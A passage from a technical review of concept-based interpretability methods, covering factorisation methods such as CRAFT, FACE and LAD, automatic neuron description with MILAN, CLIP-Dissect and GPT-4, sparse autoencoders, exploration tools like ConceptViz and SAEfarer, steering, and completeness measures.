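The methods rank in reverse order in the two columns, which supports the argument against relying on reconstruction. FACE should do best on divergence because it is the only one of the three that minimises it. Its lead over CRAFT is small here, but was much larger with a lighter network, MobileNetV2 (0.221 against 0.400).

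Rebuilding activations from concepts can change many of the predictions for an individual class. In a test on photographs that ResNet-34 had classified correctly, the model classified only 40% of the "train" pictures correctly from CRAFT's rebuilt activations. With FACE's, it kept every prediction in all the classes tested.

The penalty needs tuning. On ImageNet, a λ of just 0.00001 was enough to improve insertion and deletion scores, but the scores dropped sharply once λ reached about 1,000. For a network that sorted faces into four groups, the scores kept improving until λ reached about 100,000.

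FACE's concepts can also look less natural. For the class "grey hair", CRAFT highlighted hair, ICE the forehead and FACE parts of the face. Bhusal and colleagues take this to mean that the network relies on facial features. That could be true, since age shows in a face, but FACE's better average scores don't establish it for this class. Testing the network on photographs of the same faces with different hair would check it directly. The researchers didn't run a user study, so nobody knows whether the penalty makes concepts harder to understand.

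### Names first, patterns second

ICE, CRAFT and FACE all produce numbered concepts that someone has to interpret. Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), which Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, introduced, starts with the names:

1. The language model GPT-4o mini proposes 25 short phrases for a class, such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers" for a cat. Filters remove the class name, vague words and near-duplicates.
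2. For each training image, LAD makes 49 copies, each with a small red circle at a different position. CLIP, the model trained on images and captions, scores how well every copy matches every phrase. The scores form a table, S, with a row for each position and a column for each phrase.
3. LAD keeps S fixed and learns only the patterns, H, that best rebuild the classifier's activations.
4. For a new image, it keeps H fixed and finds the non-negative weights that best rebuild the activations.

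With the same letters for all four methods, the differences are easy to see:

| Method | One row of A | What it minimises | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | one image position | ‖A − WH‖ | W and H |
| CRAFT | one crop | ½‖A − WH‖² | W and H |
| FACE | one image or crop | ½‖A − WH‖² + λ · KL(p ‖ q) | W and H |
| LAD | one image position | ½‖A − SH‖² | H only |

Step 4 doesn't use CLIP. On a new photograph, the method marks "pointy ears" wherever the learned pattern fits the activations, even if CLIP would not detect ears there. Akash and colleagues consider this a strength, because the classifier's own activations determine which concepts matter. It also means that a pattern isn't guaranteed to keep the meaning of its name. The evidence that the names fit consists of example images, such as electric guitars on which "maple neck" marks the neck each time.

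LAD's display also gives each concept a percentage, but this is the concept's share of the reconstructed activations, not of the class score. In the wheel-and-sky photograph, the sky would get 57% and the wheel 43%.

### Four methods on 500 classes

Akash and colleagues, who include the lead researcher on FACE, compared all four methods with 25 concepts per class. They used ResNet34 on 500 ImageNet classes and ResNet50 on 364 Places365 scene classes. The insertion score is the area under the accuracy curve as concepts are added back in order of importance, and the deletion score is the area above the curve as they are removed. Higher is better for both. The deletion score is close to 1 if accuracy collapses after the first removal.

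| Images | Method | Agreement | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ICE | 0.997 | 0.907 | 0.545 |
| | CRAFT | 0.976 | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| | LAD | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| | FACE | 0.998 | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| Places365 | ICE | 0.995 | 0.887 | 0.631 |
| | CRAFT | 0.947 | 0.868 | 0.828 |
| | LAD | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.880 |
| | FACE | 0.994 | 0.925 | 0.919 |

The methods differ little in how well they match the original predictions. On ImageNet, their agreement scores vary by 0.024, while their deletion scores vary by 0.394. ICE does better than CRAFT on agreement but much worse on deletion. One likely reason is that ICE and LAD fit separate weights at every position. On a 7-by-7 grid, that gives them 1,225 numbers with which to rebuild each image, whereas CRAFT has 25. With that many numbers, even poorly chosen patterns can reproduce a prediction.

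On a vision transformer, LAD scored 0.98 on agreement and 0.02 on deletion. This transformer makes its prediction from a separate summary vector, which LAD does not change, so the prediction stays the same under almost any change to the concepts. The concept maps were also poor. The map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and the map for "cold blooded", for a crocodile, marked rock and water.

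Agreement can still show when a method fails outright. On the small network MobileNetV3, agreement fell to 0.839 for CRAFT and 0.856 for FACE but stayed at 0.999 for LAD.

A low deletion score may accurately reflect a network that spreads its evidence over many concepts. The score also depends on the number of concepts. If removing the top three always destroys the prediction, the prediction fails 30% of the way through a list of ten but 3% of the way through a list of 100. LAD's deletion score rose from 0.860 with 10 concepts to 0.956 with 100, although its reconstruction error changed little (1.477 and 1.382). The comparison in the table is fairer because every method used 25 concepts.

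### What a vocabulary can miss

Akash and colleagues replaced the fixed table S with learned weights to test whether the names do more than label the patterns. Agreement stayed at 1.000 and insertion dropped only from 0.973 to 0.942, but deletion fell from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that language steers the factorisation towards directions the classifier uses.

The score does fall without the anchor, but the reason is less certain. Without the anchor, LAD is almost the same method as ICE, which scored 0.545, so the experiment in effect compares LAD with its weakest rival. CRAFT reached 0.808 without using language. It's also possible that fixing the weights helps regardless of what the words mean. A good control would be to give the "cat" class a vocabulary meant for guitars. If the deletion score stayed near 0.9, the meaning of the words would explain little of LAD's result.

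In principle, a supplied vocabulary could easily miss what the classifier uses. The language model is given the class name but no information about the network, so it lists what people associate with cats or cartons. It would be unlikely to suggest the Chinese watermark that Dreyer and colleagues found influencing "carton" predictions, and no everyday phrase describes the JPEG compression that misled ProtoPNet.

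Worse, a missing concept can appear under another name. Suppose one unit responds to cardboard and another to the watermark, and the "carton" score uses only the watermark unit. If both units have an activation of 1 wherever CLIP sees "brown cardboard", the best pattern for that phrase is (1, 1), and deleting it takes the score from 1 to 0. The concept passes the deletion test under the wrong name, and only a picture of cardboard without a watermark would reveal the mistake.

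Akash and colleagues accept part of this. They say FACE gets higher deletion scores on ImageNet and Places365 because it can include directions that people can't interpret, whereas LAD recovers only evidence that its phrases can express.

In medical tests, LAD had the best deletion score on photographs of the retina, where signs of disease are small and distinct (0.954, against 0.863 for FACE). It was also the best on photographs of skin lesions, but scored only 0.418. Phrases such as "irregular shape" marked the edge of a mole but not its pigmented centre, although dermatologists pay most attention to the texture inside. Removing those concepts changed the predictions little, so the researchers infer that the network was relying on the interior, which its named concepts mostly failed to cover.

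### Are the parts additive?

All the methods so far rebuild activations by adding patterns together. *TraNCE* (Akpudo, Gao and colleagues, 2025) argues that a real network's activations may not be sums of this kind, especially when classes differ only in fine details.

For example, suppose that as a concept's strength t grows, two units respond with t and t². At strengths of 1 and 2, the activations are (1, 1) and (2, 4). Neither is a multiple of the other, so no single pattern can rebuild both, and a factorisation needs two concepts where there is really one. A curved function of t can rebuild both from one concept.

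TraNCE therefore replaces factorisation with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress activations into a few numbers and reconstruct the activations from them without being restricted to sums. The drawback is that a concept no longer has one fixed weight in the class score. If the score in the example equals the second unit, raising t from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the score, while raising it from 1 to 2 adds 3.

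TraNCE's measured benefit is slight. Akpudo and colleagues use a score that combines how close the surrogate's outputs are to the network's with how consistently the two vary together. On ResNet50, TraNCE scored 98.9% for the Australian kelpie, a dog breed, compared with 98.7% for CRAFT and 97.4% for ICE. CRAFT scored slightly higher than TraNCE for macaws on ResNet50 and for kelpies on InceptionV3.

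These scores measure how closely outputs match, and the other methods differed least on that kind of test. The scores also come mainly from the last layers, where the rest of the classifier is linear and sums of concepts already work well. A nonlinear description should help more at earlier layers, but TraNCE's own scores fell there. TraNCE also takes longer to train, depends on well-chosen settings, and still produces duplicate concepts. Only 15 to 24 of the 32 concepts per class were clearly distinct from the rest.

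*Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) keeps ICE's additive concepts but uses a decision tree to get from them to a prediction.

### Tracing contributions exactly

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) introduces an interpretable classifier rather than explaining an ordinary network. Each class score is exactly the sum of contributions from concepts, whichever layer the concepts are in.

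The classifier consists of B-cos layers, an existing design. Each unit computes

output = (w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B − 1),

where w is the unit's weights scaled to length 1, cos(w, x) is their cosine similarity to the input x, and B is a setting above 1. The output is large only when the input points the same way as the weights. For any given input, the cosine is just a number, so the unit acts like an ordinary weighted sum whose weights happen to depend on the input. A stack of such layers also reduces to one weighted sum. The layers have no added constants, which would be amounts that belong to no concept.

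FaCT then inserts a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds activations from a large dictionary of directions, which serve as the concepts. The dictionary has 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, of which usually 16 or 32 are active at each position. The rest of the classifier receives only the rebuilt activations, so no information can bypass the concepts. In one picture of a school bus, an early-layer concept for the colour yellow contributed 4.3% of the class score. The same arithmetic gives each pixel's contribution to a concept, and each concept's contribution to the concepts in the next layer.

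Even when contributions sum exactly to the output, removing a component of the input can change the output by a different amount than that component contributed. With B = 2, weights of (0.6, 0.8) and an input of (3, 4), the cosine is 1 and the output is 5, with contributions of 1.8 and 3.2 from the two components. Removing the second component lowers the cosine to 0.6 and the output to 1.08, a drop of 3.92 compared with its contribution of 3.2.

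The contributions still ranked concepts well in practice. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of contribution, class scores and accuracy fell faster than when they ordered them by Sobol indices or gradients, particularly at early layers. The Sobol indices were at a disadvantage because, with so many concepts, even a much coarser estimate than CRAFT's needed over 32,000 runs of the network per image.

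Some of the steep fall at early layers came from a few concepts that were active in every image. The researchers suspect that these represent the average activations. They are essential to the prediction but explain nothing about a particular image. FaCT's ranking was still the best when the researchers left these concepts in place.

FaCT shares concepts between classes, which makes mistakes easier to examine. For a basketball picture that the network labelled "volleyball", concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs supported both classes, and each class also had its own concept. CRAFT finds concepts for one class at a time, so what looked like the same floor appeared as two unconnected concepts.

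In a study, 38 volunteers rated FaCT's concepts as much easier to interpret than the channels of the same kind of network. Marking where a concept was active helped most at early layers, where it raised ratings by about half a point on a five-point scale. The study did not include concepts from CRAFT, but a separate test did. That test used another image model, DINOv2, to assess whether a concept marks similar things in different pictures. FaCT's concepts were more consistent than CRAFT's, and scored 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the network's own channels.

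FaCT lost less than 3% accuracy on ImageNet compared with the same B-cos networks without concepts, and added under 0.2 milliseconds of running time per image. Its larger drawback is that it can't explain an existing standard classifier. Users would have to switch to a B-cos network and then train an autoencoder for each layer they wanted to inspect. Exact tracing also doesn't make every concept understandable. Some got low ratings, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues leave open whether a network without such concepts could be as accurate.

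## Sparse dictionaries and machine-written names, 2022 to 2026

LAD got its concept names from a language model, and FaCT found its concepts with a sparse autoencoder. Researchers had already used both techniques to address two problems with tools such as NeuroCartography. People had to label every group of neurons by hand, and a neuron that responded to several unrelated things had no good label. From 2022, researchers built systems that write the labels automatically. From 2023, many also replaced the neurons with new directions, each meant to have a single meaning.

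### Labels without a fixed list

Network Dissection could only label a channel with a concept from its list. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, introduced MILAN, which writes a phrase instead. For each of about 20,000 units from seven networks, they showed three people the image regions that most strongly activated the unit and asked them to describe what the regions had in common.

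Two models learned from these answers. One estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would give the description d to a set of regions E. The other estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use that description for any unit at all. For a new unit, MILAN takes the 15 images that activate it most and selects, from 50 candidates, the description with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d).

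The second term favours descriptions that people rarely use for other units. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.10 for these regions and 0.05 in general, while "grass near animals" has probabilities of 0.06 and 0.0005. An ordinary captioning model would choose "animals", but the formula gives "animals" −1.70 and "grass near animals" −1.29, so it selects the more specific phrase. Giving the second term its full weight would penalise common words such as "the" too heavily for the phrases to read naturally.

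On four networks left out of the training data, MILAN's descriptions scored between 0.31 and 0.38 for similarity to people's descriptions, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection's. MILAN still made odd mistakes, such as calling brass instruments "noodle dishes". Both MILAN and the people saw only the images that activated each unit most strongly, so their agreement is weak evidence of what a unit does on other images.

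A better test was to use the descriptions to choose which units to delete from a network. Hernandez and colleagues trained a classifier on ten classes, with the correct class name written in the corner of half the pictures. On test pictures with a randomly chosen name in the corner, its accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on pictures without misleading text. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. Deleting 13 of these raised accuracy by 4.9 points, whereas deleting units of any kind by the same procedure gained less than one point. The researchers used the misleading pictures to decide when to stop deleting, but a version that didn't use them still gained 3.1 points. The descriptions therefore helped to find units that affected predictions, although deleting those units recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

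Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, removed the need for human descriptions. Their method has three steps:

1. CLIP scores how well each word in a list fits each image in a collection. The usual list is the 20,000 most common English words.
2. The network under study processes the same images, and the method records each neuron's average activation on each one.
3. Each neuron gets the word whose scores best match its activations.

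The accuracy of the names depends greatly on how step 3 measures a match. Oikarinen and Weng tested four measures on the output units of a ResNet-50, where the correct name for each unit is its class name. With the 1,000 class names as the word list, they named 15.9% of the units correctly using cosine similarity and 95.0% using the best measure. The best measure uses only the 100 images that activate a neuron most and, like MILAN's formula, lowers the scores of words that also suit other neurons.

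CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of the network in under four minutes, compared with 55 minutes for MILAN and more than four hours for Network Dissection. It could also name things that were not in the images. Using a collection with no pictures of birds, it gave 22 of 59 bird units the correct species, because CLIP's scores for a species still rose and fell with the unit's activations on pictures of other things.

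Output units are easy to describe because training gives each one a single meaning that has a name. Oikarinen and Weng judged CLIP-Dissect's descriptions of 500 randomly chosen neurons to be a good match 65.5% of the time. CLIP-Dissect doesn't account for where in the image a neuron responds, and CLIP may not cover the vocabulary of a specialised field such as astronomy. Some neurons do different things at different levels of activation, which a single word can't describe.

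### GPT-4 describes GPT-2

A language model processes its input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron has an activation for every token. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), they ran 60,000 text excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, GPT-4 received the five excerpts with the highest activations, along with the activations, and wrote a short description.

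Bills and colleagues then scored the descriptions automatically. GPT-4 read a description and predicted the neuron's activation on each token in some text excerpts, and the score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. The average over all 307,200 neurons was only 0.15, as *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) reports, and many descriptions were too broad. A low score could mean that GPT-4 missed the pattern or that the neuron has no pattern that a sentence can describe.

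In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found that even the highest scores overstated how well descriptions fitted their neurons. They took 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8 and used new sentences to check whether each neuron responded to words that fitted its description, and whether the description covered words that had activated the neuron.

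The neurons responded to 64% of the words that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered 50% of the words that activated the neurons. One neuron described as responding to "days of the week" stayed inactive on a sentence about Thursday but responded to one about the Declaration of Independence. F1, which combines the two measures, averaged 0.56, compared with zero when the researchers paired descriptions with random neurons. The descriptions were therefore informative, but GPT-4's score did not indicate which ones were accurate, as its correlation with F1 across these 300 descriptions was −0.1.

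Huang, Geiger and colleagues trace the problem to how the score was calculated. It used ten excerpts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 mentions 2001, there is only about a 0.5% chance that the five random excerpts include one. The description will almost certainly get a perfect score, even though half of what it predicts is wrong.

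Huang, Geiger and colleagues also tested whether the described neurons affected the model's output. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If some neurons encode the year, giving them the activations they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers made such swaps for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together account for 27% of the descriptions.

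For every task except those involving numbers, swapping the neurons that GPT-4's descriptions picked out had about as much effect as swapping random ones. Swapping neurons chosen by how closely their activations followed the relevant words had a much larger effect. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. So the model used neurons that carry these concepts, but the descriptions mostly failed to identify them. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer in the expected way.

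They also question whether ordinary language is precise enough. It's unclear whether the description "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks, and more than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to".

### Testing the tests

Testing a description of an image neuron requires pictures that match the description, and no labelled collection covers every possible phrase. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) therefore generates pictures from the description with a text-to-image model. It runs them through the network and compares the neuron's activations with those on ordinary photographs. One of its two scores is the probability that a generated picture activates the neuron more than an ordinary one does, so 0.5 is chance. For output units, the correct class name scored 0.98 or 0.99, while random names scored between 0.44 and 0.49.

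Kopf and colleagues then tested 50 neurons near the end of each of six networks. Besides MILAN and CLIP-Dissect, they included INVERT, which picks the dataset label that a neuron separates best from everything else.

| Network and training images | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
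| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

INVERT has an advantage because it chooses labels by the same kind of score that the comparison uses. MILAN did little better than chance, partly because it produces phrases such as "white areas" and "similar patterns" that an image generator can't easily draw. This makes the comparison somewhat unfair to MILAN, although phrases that are so hard to picture also explain little. In an ImageNet ResNet18, all the methods did worse in the early layers.

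The high scores have their own weakness, which *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates with a neuron that responds to pets. The neuron is active on images of two dogs and a cat, but not on those of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Description | Active images that fit it | Fitting images that activate the neuron | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
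| cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| pet | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| animal | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

People who check a description only against a neuron's strongest images are measuring what the first column of figures shows, and there "animal" scores as well as "pet". CoSy instead generates images from the description, which is closer to the second column, where "dog" scores as well as "pet". It could therefore give "cat" a near-perfect score for the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats and cars, even though that description leaves out cars.

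Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two checks for any measure of a description's quality. The first randomly removes half of a correct concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The second adds random labels until there are twice as many, which makes it too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. They tried 18 measures on units from image and language models, and five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the area under the precision–recall curve and the overlap score that Network Dissection had used in 2017.

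Both of CoSy's scores failed when labels were missing. Correlation passed on a random sample of inputs, where it fell for 99.9% of units after the researchers added false labels. When half of the inputs were those that activated the unit most strongly, similar to OpenAI's scoring, it fell for only 60%. This agrees with what Huang, Geiger and colleagues had found. Most failures came from rare concepts, because a few wrong labels barely change a measure dominated by the many inputs that lack the concept.

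Oikarinen and colleagues describe their checks as necessary but not sufficient. They also concern only how well a description predicts a unit's activations, not how the unit affects the output.

### Replacing neurons with directions

Better descriptions can't give a single meaning to a neuron that has several. A **sparse autoencoder** instead looks for directions in activation space that are easier to name. It's a small network with one hidden layer, which researchers train on the activations of the network they want to explain. For an activation vector x, it computes

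z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec,

where f is usually a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and each column of W_dec is the direction that stands for that feature. Training makes the rebuilt activations x̂ as close as possible to x while keeping most of z at zero, either by penalising large values or by limiting how many entries can be active.

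In the earlier three-unit example, unit 1 responded to both cat faces and car fronts. A sparse dictionary can separate these two meanings by using one direction for cat faces, (1, 1, 0), and another for car fronts, (1, 0, 1). The encoder computes the cat feature from unit 2 and the car feature from unit 3.

| Picture | Activations x | Features z (cat, car) | Rebuilt activations |
|---|---|---|---|
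| Cat face | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Car front | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Both | (2, 1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 1, 1) |

Describing the cat face takes two active units but only one active feature.

Real dictionaries usually have many more directions than the layer has units. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) used a dictionary of 6,144 features for a layer with 768 numbers per token, and allowed only eight features to be active at a time. The extra directions can allow several ways to rebuild the same activations. In a layer with two units and the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the activations (1, 1) could come from the third feature alone or from the other two together. Preferring fewer active features favours the third alone, but this preference is a guess about how the network represents things and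 may be wrong.

The method is closely related to the non-negative factorisation behind ICE and CRAFT. Both approximate activations as a sum of patterns with non-negative weights, so z corresponds to a row of W, and the directions in W_dec correspond to the rows of H. But a sparse autoencoder's directions may contain negative numbers, and its dictionary usually covers all kinds of input instead of one class. It also computes the weights for a new input in a single step, whereas factorisation has to solve for them. The basic training objective rewards only accurate reconstruction, which is the same weakness that FACE was designed to correct.

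### Different dictionaries and random networks

Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether repeated training finds the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, they trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. For one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features in each dictionary, only about 30% of the features were shared. One run can therefore show that a direction is useful for describing the activations, but not that it belongs to the one correct description.

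Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) proposed a remedy for image models in *Archetypal SAE*. Each direction must be a weighted average of real activations, or lie close to one, which rules out directions far from anything the network produces. If the real activations were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the dictionary could include (0.5, 0.5) but not (3, −2). ProtoFac had used a stricter version, requiring every pattern to be the activations of a real example. The restriction in *Archetypal SAE* made the dictionaries much more stable, and the version that allowed directions close to an average rebuilt activations about as well as standard autoencoders. A stable dictionary is easier to study and to compare between researchers, but a direction can appear in every run without affecting the output.

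Another problem is that sparse autoencoder features from language models with random weights can receive about the same automatic interpretability scores as features from trained models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues reported this in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), which repeated the randomisation test that Adebayo and colleagues had used on heat maps.

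An autoencoder can find a feature for "Thursday" in a random network that has learned nothing about days, because the network still turns the same word into similar activations each time. A high readability score is therefore not evidence that a network learned the concept, though this doesn't show that features from trained networks are meaningless.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) kept the network trained and instead fixed parts of the autoencoder, such as the directions, at random values. These autoencoders came close to fully trained ones on interpretability and on tests of editing the model's behaviour. The second finding is more troubling, because editing was supposed to provide the evidence that readability could not.

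### A query in ConceptViz

A dictionary with thousands of features for every layer is too large to read through, so researchers built tools to search it. *ConceptViz* works with Gemma-2-2b, a language model with 26 layers. Each layer has its own sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, and GPT-4o mini wrote a description of each feature from texts that strongly activate it.

In one demonstration of ConceptViz, a user searches for "plant". The tool suggests a longer query, "words related to plant and its associations with cultivation, agriculture", and an embedding model turns the query and all the descriptions into vectors for comparison. To recommend a layer, ConceptViz ranks the layers by how many of the 10 closest matches come from each, does the same for the closest 100 and 1,000, and averages the three rankings. The user chooses the autoencoder for layer 4.

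A map then shows that layer's features, with similar descriptions close together and the matches highlighted. In a cluster labelled "environmental", the user finds feature 983, described as "references to plants and plant-related topics". The tool also multiplies the feature's direction by the model's output weights, which roughly shows which words the feature makes more likely, including "plant", "plants" and "planted".

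The next display ranks sample texts by how strongly they activate the feature and by how similar they are to its description. One text that ranks high for activation but low for similarity uses "plant" to mean a factory. The user suspects that the feature mainly recognises the word, whatever it means, and finds further support by typing in new sentences.

Finally, the user steers the model by adding the feature's direction to the layer's activations while the model writes:

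new activations = old activations + strength × direction.

The prompt is "I walked into the most beautiful garden in the world and wanted". With a positive strength, the continuation mentions more plants and uses more botanical words, while with a negative one it focuses more on the surroundings and the visitor's feelings.

The search uses only machine-written descriptions, so a plant feature with a bad description may never appear. The steering prompt also made the botanical meaning likely from the start. A prompt about a car factory would have been a better test of whether the feature pushes the model towards vegetation or only towards the word "plant".

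In a second demonstration, the user tested new inputs and distinguished two features that had looked alike. Both responded to superhero names, but one also responded to Harry Potter and did not respond to heroes from mythology and folklore, such as Hercules. The user concluded that this feature represents characters from entertainment franchises, a specific claim that anyone can check with more names.

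Twelve computer science students who had taken part in research on language models tried ConceptViz. After 20 minutes of training, they spent 20 minutes looking for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 exploring a topic they chose. Their average ratings on ten questions ranged from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5. They particularly liked the steering display, although one noted that it could take several attempts to learn anything useful. As with ConceptExplainer, the researchers reported no comparison with another tool and no check of the participants' conclusions.

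### Other explorers

ConceptViz takes its descriptions and example texts from Neuronpedia, a public website launched in 2023 where people can look up features, test them on their own text and steer models with them. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) present SAE Semantic Explorer, which uses Neuronpedia's search. The tool starts from a list of concepts rather than a single query. One such list has 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories. In each layer, the tool retrieves the features whose descriptions are similar enough to a concept on the list.

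ConceptViz's map places features together if their descriptions are alike, while SAE Semantic Explorer's map uses the features' directions. Only the second map can show when two features with similar descriptions point in unrelated directions.

Yan and colleagues also add a display that avoids reducing thousands of dimensions to two. Their method, ball mapper, covers the features with overlapping balls in the original space, draws each ball as a point and connects two points if their balls share a feature. In one case, it kept together two features for music albums that were nearest neighbours in the original space but that the ordinary map had separated.

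With this tool, Yan and colleagues saw features for food and electronic devices mixed together in Gemma-2-2b's first layer and more clearly separated in its last. Searches for "fox" kept returning features for Fox News, with "wolf" nearby. These examples show how the dictionary is arranged but don't test the model's behaviour. Yan and colleagues give them instead of a user study and acknowledge that the results depend on the quality of the automatic descriptions.

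Kerrigan and colleagues designed their tool, SAEfarer, for models that classify text, so that users have something definite to explain, the model's predictions and mistakes. In their example, the model sorts news articles into world, sports, business and science or technology. A user can search for features associated with a particular error, such as labelling technology articles "business". The tool ranks features by the percentage of the articles activating each one that have this error.

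The ranking treats weak and strong activations alike, though they can mean different things. One feature's strongest activations were all about nuclear weapons and similar arms, while its weaker ones concerned international conflict in general. Another responded most strongly to the Space Shuttle, but weakly to an aircraft carrier called Enterprise and to the verb "shuttled". Descriptions based on the strongest examples would miss these weaker meanings.

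Five PhD students who study interpretability tested SAEfarer in two-hour video sessions, including 30 minutes exploring the news model freely. Their scores on a standard usability questionnaire ranged from 70 to 90 out of 100 and averaged 79, which counts as "good". They found the rankings helpful but wanted to read whole articles, since a short extract often didn't show whether the model or the label was wrong. Some doubted the features themselves because they could not interpret them or reproduce their behaviour with new text.

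Kerrigan and colleagues say that their rankings show correlation, not cause. A feature for company names might be common in misclassified technology articles because those articles mention companies. SAEfarer has no steering display for testing whether the feature causes the errors.

### What steering can show

Steering provides evidence unavailable from a search or a map. If adding a direction reliably makes a model write about plants, the later layers respond to that direction in a way that fits its name. To be convincing, the effect should be stronger than that of a random direction of the same length and appear with many prompts.

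But a model can respond to a direction that it never uses on ordinary text. Suppose a feature's strength is between 0 and 1 on real text, and a later unit outputs the amount by which that strength exceeds 5. On real text, the unit always outputs zero. If a user raises the feature from 0 to 10, the unit outputs 5 and the generated text may change dramatically. The swaps by Huang, Geiger and colleagues avoid this particular problem, because each neuron gets an activation it has on a real input.

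A successful steering experiment doesn't show that the dictionary found the best direction for the concept. Yan and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoders can do worse at steering than simpler methods.

Negative steering differs from removing a concept because it can subtract more of the concept than the input contains. In the example with the cat and the car, a picture of both has the activations (2, 1, 1). Removing the cat feature would leave (1, 0, 1), the activations for a car alone. Steering with a strength of −3 gives (−1, −2, 1), which matches no picture in the example. If the prediction changes, the cause could be the missing cat or the unnatural activations.

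## Testing whether concepts are faithful, 2020 to 2026

Steering a model or deleting a concept tests one direction at a time, so neither method can show whether a set of concepts leaves out something the network needs. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to measure such omissions. Researchers later found that useless concepts can score well on such measures. By 2026, researchers were evaluating the tests with random concepts and with artificial images whose concepts they knew in advance.

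### Completeness and ConceptSHAP

A set of concepts is complete if the concepts' strengths in each input are enough to predict as accurately as the network does. To measure this, Yeh and colleagues keep the later part of the network, g, as it is. They train a decoder that turns concept strengths back into activations, run g on the result and count the correct answers. The **completeness score** is

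(accuracy from concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing).

A completeness score of 0 means that the concepts do no better than guessing, and 1 means that they do as well as the network. Suppose a network chooses between two classes and is right 90% of the time, while guessing is right 50% of the time. If "wheel" and "sky" together give 86% accuracy, their completeness is (86 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 0.9. If "wheel" alone gives 80% and "sky" alone gives 60%, their separate scores are 0.75 and 0.25.

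**ConceptSHAP** divides the completeness of a set of concepts among its members using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a joint result among the players who produced it. It adds the concepts one at a time in every possible order and averages the increase in completeness that each one brings. In a set of two concepts, "wheel" adds 0.75 when it comes first and 0.65 when it comes after "sky", so its share is 0.70. "Sky" adds 0.25 when it comes first and 0.15 when it comes after "wheel", so its share is 0.20. The shares add up to 0.9, the completeness of the whole set.

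This score compares the answers with the correct labels, not with the network's own answers. Reproducing the network's mistakes doesn't raise the score, although an explanation of the network should reproduce them. Kůr and colleagues therefore define completeness by how closely any function of the concept strengths could match the network's outputs. They call the smallest possible gap the completeness error.

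### From reconstruction to prediction

In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) treat most ways of discovering concepts as versions of one procedure. An encoder turns a layer's activations into concept strengths, and a decoder turns the strengths back into activations by adding patterns together. In clustering, as in ACE, the encoder gives the nearest cluster a strength of 1 and the others 0. Non-negative factorisation and sparse autoencoders fit the same description, so a result about encoders and decoders in general applies to all these methods.

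Kůr and colleagues use this view to prove a chain of limits:

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error.

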